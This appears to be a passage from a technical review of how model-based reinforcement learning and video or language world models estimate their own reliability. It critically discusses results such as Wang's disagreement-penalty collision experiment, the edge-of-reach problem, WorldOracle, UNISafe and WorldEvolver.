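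They suggest that this principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, which learns its model by predicting rewards, values and policies. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the principle to learning to reach goals from recorded data, and trains its model only on the returns that followed in the log. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys these and other responses to the mismatch.

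Disagreement between ensemble members about the next state is a poor measure of how reliable a model of this kind is. Two members may predict different states that have the same value, which does no harm. They may also predict similar states whose values differ greatly, and this can change which action the planner chooses.

### A penalty for doubt that was followed by more collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether disagreement can keep a robot safe. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-meter-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with a lidar that measured distance along 32 beams. At each step, the planner sampled 50 sequences of 10 actions and picked the one with the lowest sum of the predicted final distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and $\lambda$ times a risk signal.

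Wang compared four risk signals, keeping the model and the planner the same:

- **Disagreement** is the spread among the predictions of three ensemble members, or among repeated predictions with dropout for a single network.
- **The collision predictor** is a small network trained on about 50,000 past state-action pairs, each labeled by whether the next step ended in a collision.
- **Time to collision** is the number of predicted steps before the robot comes within 0.4 meters of an obstacle.
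- **Smallest lidar distance** is the shortest distance to an obstacle along the predicted path, with the obstacles held at their current positions.

The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Smallest lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

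Collisions increased when the planner penalized disagreement and decreased with every other signal. Wang attributes the increase to disagreement and danger occurring in different places. Disagreement is high in open areas where the model has little data, while an obstacle that the lidar has already detected is fairly predictable. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore move from open space into a narrow gap between obstacles. Over about 50,000 states, disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle (0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones).

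These correlations better explain why the penalty didn't help than why it did harm. Wang calls disagreement "anti-correlated" with safety, but its overall correlation with danger is weakly positive, and the correlation of −0.06 is close to zero. The rise from 26% to 34% is also uncertain. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same episodes for every signal, which makes the comparison more precise, but reports a paired test only for disagreement against the collision predictor, where the difference (34% against 14%) is clear.

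The planner's cost function is another reason for caution. With $\lambda = 0$, it doesn't penalize collisions, so the planner will choose a path through an obstacle if the path ends near the goal. The three successful signals supply the missing penalty. The lidar signal nearly defines the outcome, since a collision occurs when the distance to an obstacle becomes too small. Disagreement was not meant to penalize bad outcomes. MOPO's penalty, for example, only corrects for model error, and a separate reward model scores the outcome.

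The collision predictor is the fairer comparison, because it had to learn to recognize danger. It cut collisions by a little under half, which is useful but far less than the "order of magnitude" reduction the paper claims for it. It also learned from real collisions, and a robot that must not crash would have to get such data from a simulator.

The experiment used one small simulated environment, and three ensemble members give only a rough measure of disagreement. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything relevant and where a small change in its path can suddenly lead to a much worse outcome. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics.

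### Where penalties have helped

Most of the evidence for penalties comes from that easier kind of task, such as the D4RL locomotion tasks on which MOPO and MOReL did well. In those tasks, the agent observes the robot's full state and the reward reflects what the designer wants, so the penalty only has to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors.

Lu and colleagues tested a penalty more directly tied to the choice between plans. Three separately trained copies of a model score every candidate plan. The planner puts the copies' scores on the same scale, which removes any shift that affects all candidates equally. It then averages each plan's three scores and adds a penalty if the copies disagree about how good that plan is.

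On the saved candidates, averaging alone improved the choice in 16 of 18 combinations, while averaging with the penalty improved it in 12. On a block-pushing task where the robot replanned as it went, it succeeded 89.6% of the time with a single copy, 90.8% with averaging, and 92.0% with averaging and the penalty. A gain of 1.2 points on one task is weak evidence that the penalty helps. Neither method can remove errors that all the copies share, and copies trained in the same way shared most of their errors.

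The D4RL results may also have a different explanation from the one that MOPO's and MOReL's designers gave.

### Values that nothing corrects

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned transition model with the real dynamics and left everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on model uncertainty becomes zero. Performance collapsed on most datasets, though it should have improved if model error had been the only problem. The scores below are from datasets that mix expert and mediocre behavior. MOBILE penalizes uncertainty, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

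| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real dynamics | RAVL, real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |

Short rollouts from recorded states cause this problem. If every rollout lasts five steps, there may be states that no policy can reach in fewer than five. Such a state appears only at the end of a rollout. The agent uses the state's stored value to update the value of the state before it, but never simulates an action from the final state, so nothing corrects the stored value. The policy then learns to reach whichever of these states is most overvalued, and the error spreads to the rest of the state space. These states are real, unlike the impossible states that corrupted values in Dyna, and the model may predict them perfectly.

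Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, 10-step rollouts and a 30-step task. The agent failed at first, but the problem was completely solved when they supplied the correct values for the states at the edge, which made up only 0.4% of those sampled. On the benchmark, where the model was learned, they also checked whether overestimated rewards could explain the exploding values. To do so, the rewards would have had to be around $10^8$, but they stayed below 10.

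They conclude that uncertainty penalties work on this benchmark largely by accident. A learned model tends to be uncertain far from the data, which is also where rollouts end in states with untrained values. The penalty discourages the policy from going there, although it measures uncertainty about the model's predictions rather than about the values. As models improve, the penalty shrinks and stops keeping the policy away from those states.

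RAVL instead measures uncertainty in the value estimates. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. With learned models, it scored about as well as the best penalty methods, and it still worked when the real dynamics replaced the learned model. Sims and colleagues note that models learned from D4RL data are already very accurate. An agent with a worse model may need protection from errors in both the model and the value estimates.

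Another remedy is to use longer rollouts, as Ni and colleagues do in NEUBAY. The stored value at the end of a rollout of $H$ steps has weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200, so NEUBAY continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty becomes too high.

### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Short rollouts can also defeat a planner that uses no stored values. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied simulated robot-arm tasks in which the planner gets an image of a target state. It simulates $K$ steps of each candidate plan and scores the plan by the closest it comes to the target:

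$$J = \min_{1 \le k \le K} d(\hat{s}_{t+k},\, s^*_{t+L})$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $s^*_{t+L}$ is a state that an expert reached $L$ steps later. With a five-step rollout, planning with the real simulator succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. Planning with a learned model succeeded in 40% with the more distant target, so better predictions would hardly have helped there.

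The fault is in the score, which measures closeness to the target instead of progress toward it. To move an object, a gripper may first have to go around it, which can increase the distance to the target for a while. A planner that looks only that far ahead will reject the right plan. Good and bad plans may also end up about equally far from a distant target after five steps, so their scores barely differ.

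Longer rollouts extended the distance at which the learned model could guide planning, but making the predictor 81 times larger did not. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, extending the rollout from five steps to 20 raised success from 17% to 37%. The longer rollouts still achieved 29% when the planner evaluated fewer plans to keep the total computation the same. Ending rollouts early to avoid model error therefore lowers success, and the model's uncertainty doesn't measure that loss. The planner also needs a nearby target or an estimate of the remaining progress.

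### What to measure, and how to test it first

To help with a choice, a reliability record has to estimate how wrong the agent could be about the difference in return between its options. Suppose five ensemble members predict returns of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 for the corridor and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the shortcut. The standard deviation is 1.4 for each route, but every member predicts a return 5 higher for the corridor, so there is no disagreement about the choice. The robot's earlier ensemble predicted an average return 2.0 higher for the shortcut, but its members' estimates of that advantage had a standard deviation of 2.8, which is a good reason to doubt the choice.

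The difference has to include everything that enters the planner's score: the predicted states, the rewards, any stored value at the end of the rollout, and the measure of progress toward the goal. An engineer has to recompute it when the goal changes. Certificates such as Dual-Frontier and CURE already target differences in return, but an ensemble's spread still does not reveal errors that all its members share, so the engineer also has to compare the record with real outcomes.

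Before adding a signal to the planner's objective, Wang recommends checking how well it predicts the outcome of interest on held-out data and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a collision, the check can instead use the probability that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. A useless signal gives 0.5, and Wang's cutoff is 0.65. On this measure, disagreement scored 0.60, the collision predictor 0.97 and the lidar signal 1.00. The order matches their effect on collisions, but three signals in one environment are not enough to establish the cutoff.

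A more direct test is to run the same candidate plans in a simulator, as Lu and colleagues did. The engineer can then compute the regret of the planner's choice in each situation and check whether the record contained a warning when regret was high. The candidates should come from the planner that will use the record, with any penalty switched on, because a penalty changes which plans the planner evaluates.

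If planning still fails, replacing the predictions with real outcomes shows whether prediction errors are the cause. Min and colleagues did this for LeWorldModel. On a block-pushing task, the rank correlation between a plan's score and its true physical error rose from 0.19 to 0.63, so prediction was a large part of the problem. On a cube-moving task, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes, so the problem was the measure of distance to the goal, and a record of prediction error could not have helped.

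Alrasheed and colleagues used a test that needs only expert recordings. For targets at increasing distances, they checked whether the model scored the expert's next actions better than at least 90% of random alternatives. They predicted that planning would succeed in at least 95% of episodes on tasks where the model passed at one or more distances, and in at most 30% on tasks where it never passed. Their predictions were correct for seven of eight new tasks.

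Testing saved candidate plans is much harder on a physical robot, because nobody can return it to exactly the same state before each plan. The engineer has to compare plans from similar starting states, and needs more trials to separate the effect of the plan from differences between the starts. Plans that could destroy the robot can be tested only in a simulator, so the result depends on how accurate the simulator is for those plans.

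## Do these methods work for large video and language world models?

Researchers developed most reliability records for small world models, which predict a few dozen numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Newer world models generate video or text. For example, a robot's model may generate the next 30 seconds of camera footage, and a software agent's model may describe what a command will do. A false prediction can look as convincing as a true one. Ensembles are also much harder to train and run, because each member may have billions of parameters. Recorded demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure.

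### A missed grasp that looks like a success

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven video world models against recordings they made of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave each model the first camera image and the recorded actions, had it generate the rest of the video, and compared the result with the recording. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it holding the fruit.

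The outcome score is the percentage of checks that a video passes at the end of each attempt, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. The overall score averages this with two others, for how closely the arm and objects follow their real paths and how closely they resemble the real ones. Five of the models generated videos of a robot called AgiBot G2, for episodes of about two minutes:

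| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

About 40% of the attempts in these episodes fail, so a model that always showed success would be right about 60% of the time. Four of the five models scored below 60% even in the first 30 seconds. The comparison is rough because the checks cover more than success and failure, but it suggests a planner could learn little from these models about whether a grasp will work.

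The models were much better at predicting the robot than the things it touched. For Cosmos 3 Nano, the path score over the first 30 seconds was 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. Every model had this gap. The arm's path follows almost directly from the commands the model receives, while the object's path depends on contact. In one video, the arm's path was close to the real one, with a path score of 80.8, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

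GE-Sim 2.0 led partly because its developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, a similar robot. On a different robot, its lead over the next best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. The decline over full episodes also overstates the problem for planners that replan from real camera images. The models received no new image after the first, but these planners need only the early part of each video.

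Checking whether a video obeys the laws of physics catches some errors. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) built such a check from 761 generated robot videos that people had labeled for faults, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. *WorldPhy* (2026) reports that 13 world models still struggle to show plausible contact between robots and objects. But a video can show a physically plausible grasp succeeding when the real one would fail because the gripper is a centimeter too far to the left. Realism is a poor guide for the same reason. It did not predict regret in Kim and colleagues' tests, and *GigaWorld-1* found that consistency over long rollouts and accurate response to the robot's commands matter more for judging policies.

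### Small predictors beside the main model

An agent can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of much smaller networks instead of several complete world models. Liu and colleagues added five such networks to DreamerV3, and the main model still runs only once. Each network predicts the compressed form of the next camera image from the current state and action, and the variance of their predictions is the uncertainty $u_t$.

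Uncertainty normally rises along a rollout, so a single cutoff would remove long rollouts just for being long. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step $t$, and flag a state if

$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

Suppose uncertainty is usually 0.10 at step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.30 at step 15, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 0.30 is flagged at step 5, where the limit is 0.14, but not at step 15, where the limit is 0.40. The program discards a rollout only if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, so the policy can still learn from rollouts that briefly enter unfamiliar states. Separate limits for each step worked better than a single limit for all steps.

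In a driving simulator, the agent covered 502 meters after 100,000 training steps, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3. Filtering and an exploration bonus for uncertain states each helped on its own, and combining them worked best. However, the agent did not drive more safely. Its crash intensity was 3,064, compared with 2,449 for DreamerV3. If that figure is a total for the whole drive, the two agents crashed about equally hard per meter.

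The filter also does not measure how reliable a model is overall, because it compares each prediction with the model's usual uncertainty at that step. It removes the worst rollouts of good and bad models alike, and if a model is equally unreliable everywhere, nearly all of its rollouts pass.

### Treating an unfamiliar prediction as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a similar small ensemble to decide when to override a robot's controller. In one example, the world model for a simulated car had never been trained on the car entering a forbidden zone. When a rollout steered the car into the zone, the next predicted image showed it somewhere safe. A filter that checks only whether predicted states look dangerous would approve this plan.

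Their method, UNISafe, gives each predicted state $z$ a safety margin

$$\ell(z) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\ell_{\text{known}}$ comes from a classifier trained on recorded failures, $u$ is the ensemble's uncertainty about the transition that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a state that the classifier rates safe at 0.6 gets a margin of −0.3 if its uncertainty is 0.8.

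The filter also has to act before the robot is doomed to fail. Apart from a discount factor, it computes

$$V(z_t) = \min\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\}$$

which is the lowest margin that the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the controller's proposed action leads to a state where $V$ is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

The uncertainty has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because the car's false prediction looked familiar. In a test where the model's data contained no failures, the filter detected only 56% of unsafe states when it used the familiarity of the predicted state alone. It detected 87% when it used the familiarity of the state and action together, and 95% when it used the ensemble.

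In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
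| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The third row is relevant to robots with few recorded failures. A filter that treats everything unlike a success as dangerous prevented some failures, but far fewer than a filter that had also learned from real failures. The filter in the last row had the lowest failure rate, mainly because it interrupted the arm so often that the arm frequently didn't finish.

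Conformal calibration sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings. It limits false alarms by guaranteeing that most steps of a familiar trajectory will usually stay below the threshold, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions also stay below it. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter caught from 95% to 43%.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which were failures. When they replayed the actions from 50 runs that had knocked the tower over, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty. This is good evidence that the idea works outside a simulator, though only for one task and a model trained specifically for it.

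### Confidence for each part of a frame

A single uncertainty value for a whole video doesn't show which parts of it are doubtful. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe, which is an additional network, on the internal features of a video generator. For each small patch of each compressed frame, the probe estimates the probability that the error is below some limit. The method produces the video and the confidence estimates in one pass, so it doesn't need an ensemble.

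One version trains the probe with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the result, which is 1 if the patch is accurate and 0 if it isn't. If the patch is really accurate with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at $q = p$, so the probe does best when it outputs the true probability. For $p = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.21 if the probe outputs 0.7 and 0.30 if it outputs 1.0.

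On recordings of a real robot arm, the stated probabilities were well calibrated on average. In one generated video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the gripper, and the confidence map showed low confidence in that area. But overall, confidence correlated only weakly with error, at −0.37 for a probe trained with one error limit and −0.17 for a version that accepts any limit. RWM-U, the legged robot's model that Singh examined, had the opposite problem. Its uncertainty ranked errors well but greatly understated their size.

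As with the delivery robot's intervals, good calibration on average can hide errors in the few cases that matter. Most patches are easy to predict, such as those showing the background, but a planner choosing between two grasps depends on the few where the gripper meets the object. The planner also needs the probability that each grasp will fail, which a map of doubtful patches doesn't give directly.

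Mei and colleagues then changed the real robot's surroundings in five ways, including the lighting, the background and the look of the gripper, and recorded ten trajectories for each. The maps marked many of the resulting errors. But the calibration guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the training data, and the probe may lose track of a doubtful object in a long video. The experiments compared the maps with the errors but did not test whether the maps helped a planner make better choices.

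### Checking that the action fits the video

A planner can also check for predictions that contradict the planned action. Planners usually score a plan by how close its last predicted state is to the goal. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) point out in *ACID* that this leaves the steps in between unchecked, so they add an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that connects two successive states. If the planned action is a 2 cm movement but the predicted states imply 5 cm, the 3 cm difference worsens the plan's score. An adaptive weight keeps this penalty in proportion to the distance from the goal.

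Seo, Kim and Kwak report better planning with four world models on six tasks, including handling rigid and soft objects and navigating by camera. The planner could also match its earlier accuracy with much less computation. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses a related comparison of forward and inverse predictions to improve the world model itself.

This check needs no ensemble and no recorded failures of the planner. It is probably best at catching videos in which the robot drifts from its commands, but WorldOracle suggests that this is the smaller part of the problem. When a gripper closes on nothing but the video shows it holding fruit, the arm in the video may still move exactly as commanded, so the inverse model could recover the right action from a false prediction.

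### Probabilities from a language model

A world model that predicts in words can output an estimate of how likely an action is to succeed. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, trained one to do this for physics puzzles, such as placing a ball to knock another into a target. The model takes a picture of the puzzle and a proposed action, and outputs a probability of success and a description of the predicted outcome.

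To avoid a dataset dominated by one outcome, Xu and colleagues ran equal numbers of successful and failing actions in a simulator. This teaches the model to tell them apart but distorts its probabilities, because most possible actions fail. If only 2% of actions solve a puzzle, an action given a 90% chance by a model trained on balanced data has odds of $9 \times 2/98$, or about a 16% chance of success. The distortion is smaller for actions proposed by a good policy, and it doesn't change which action ranks first if they all come from the same source.

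In puzzles with stable physics, the agent also asks for the probabilities of up to 12 slightly different actions, or neighbors. An action's score is 75% its own stated probability and 25% the average of its neighbors' probabilities. An action rated 0.9 whose neighbors average 0.3 scores 0.75, so it ranks below one rated 0.8 whose neighbors also average 0.8. This favors plans that still work if the action is slightly off and penalizes isolated high ratings, which are more likely to be errors.

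In puzzles where tiny changes have large effects, such as pool, the agent queries the model eight times about the same action, varying the randomness of the model's output, and subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the average probability. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the penalty is never more than 0.1. It can therefore change the choice only between actions whose average probabilities are close. Repeated answers from one model also share its mistakes, as members of an ensemble often do.

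Training made a large difference. Xu and colleagues had four general-purpose models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate their own proposed actions without special training. None improved on any of the six sets of puzzles, and nearly all results got worse. On one set, GPT-o3's success rate fell from 87% to 77%. A small model gained between 0 and 6 percentage points from a world model's ratings when both had been trained on the same two sets. Xu and colleagues added the world model, its scores and the search together, so these comparisons don't show how much the checks for stability and agreement contributed. The four general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones may judge their own plans better.

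### Withholding doubtful forecasts

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filter forecasts before an agent sees them. The agent works in text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. It drafts an action, a language model forecasts the result in words, and the agent then makes its final choice. In a preliminary test, the agent made worse choices with inaccurate forecasts than with none.

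Their system, WorldEvolver, computes a confidence score from the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gave to the $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) in its forecast:

$$q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

If $q$ is below a threshold, the agent doesn't receive the forecast. The score takes almost no compute, but averaging can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose a forecast has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one, "unlocked", with a probability of 0.1. Its score is still 0.88.

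The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of five tries. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting an agent to reason before it acts.

| Language model | Tasks and agent | No forecasts | All forecasts | Confident forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Household, ReAct | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Household, ReflAct | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
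| Gemma-4-26B | Science, ReAct | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Science, ReflAct | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Household, ReAct | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Household, ReflAct | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Science, ReAct | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Science, ReflAct | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

Filtering helped in all eight rows, but often only slightly. In three rows, the gain was a single task out of 134 household tasks or 90 science tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, filtered forecasts beat no forecasts in only two of four rows, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. The filter mostly limited the harm that forecasts did to this model.

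WorldEvolver also stores each action with its real result and shows the model the five most similar past cases before each forecast. When a forecast is wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake, and later results raise or lower the rule's score. With Gemma, the share of forecasts that matched the real result word for word rose from 4% to 53% in the household simulation and from under 1% to 52% in the science one.

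Much of that accuracy did not help the agent complete tasks. When Zhang and colleagues erased the memory before each recorded trajectory, exact matches in the science simulation fell from 52% to 21%. In a separate planning test, erasing the memory before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The agent could still learn during its five tries at a task, and many wrong forecasts either didn't change its action or led to mistakes it could correct.

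### Which older ideas carry over

Of these methods, learning from past errors carries over best to large video and language world models. Mei and colleagues' probe and ICPRL's trained world model serve the same purpose as the classifiers that predicted where a robot's rope model would fail. They also need data on real outcomes, including failures. Researchers can collect such data if they plan for it. Duan and colleagues gathered 1,779 training episodes in which about a fifth of the attempts were failed or clumsy, so that models could learn what a bad action does.

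Ensemble disagreement can be used with large world models, but in a weaker form. Disagreement among five small networks can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but the networks may agree about a transition that the main model gets wrong, as Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy acknowledge. Both their tests and those of Liu and colleagues used main models trained for particular tasks, so neither shows that a few small networks can track the errors of a general video generator with billions of parameters.

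Bounds based on the accuracy of the whole prediction don't carry over to large video and language world models. The simulation lemma gives a useful bound only when the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions is small. A generated video almost never matches the real one pixel for pixel, so this distance is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is useless, even if the model predicts the grasp correctly. Dual-Frontier and CURE avoid this problem by bounding the error in the predicted difference in return between actions. But Dual-Frontier needs past cases for calibration, and these are hard to find when users keep giving the agent new kinds of tasks.

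There is little evidence from real use. Of these experiments, only the Jenga test is known to have used a reliability record to change what a physical robot did. WorldOracle used real recordings but had no planner. Its failed attempts would make a good test for confidence maps, because an engineer could check whether confidence drops at the gripper when a model shows a false grasp.

For language models, the evidence comes from puzzles, text simulations and tool-use benchmarks, including Dual-Frontier's inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues list web browsing, programming and robotics among the areas they have not tested. Their agents had five tries at each task, and Xu and colleagues' agents were allowed ten or more at some puzzles. An agent that deletes the wrong files on its first try can't undo the mistake on its second, so a success rate over several tries is weak evidence of whether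 a filter would prevent such mistakes.
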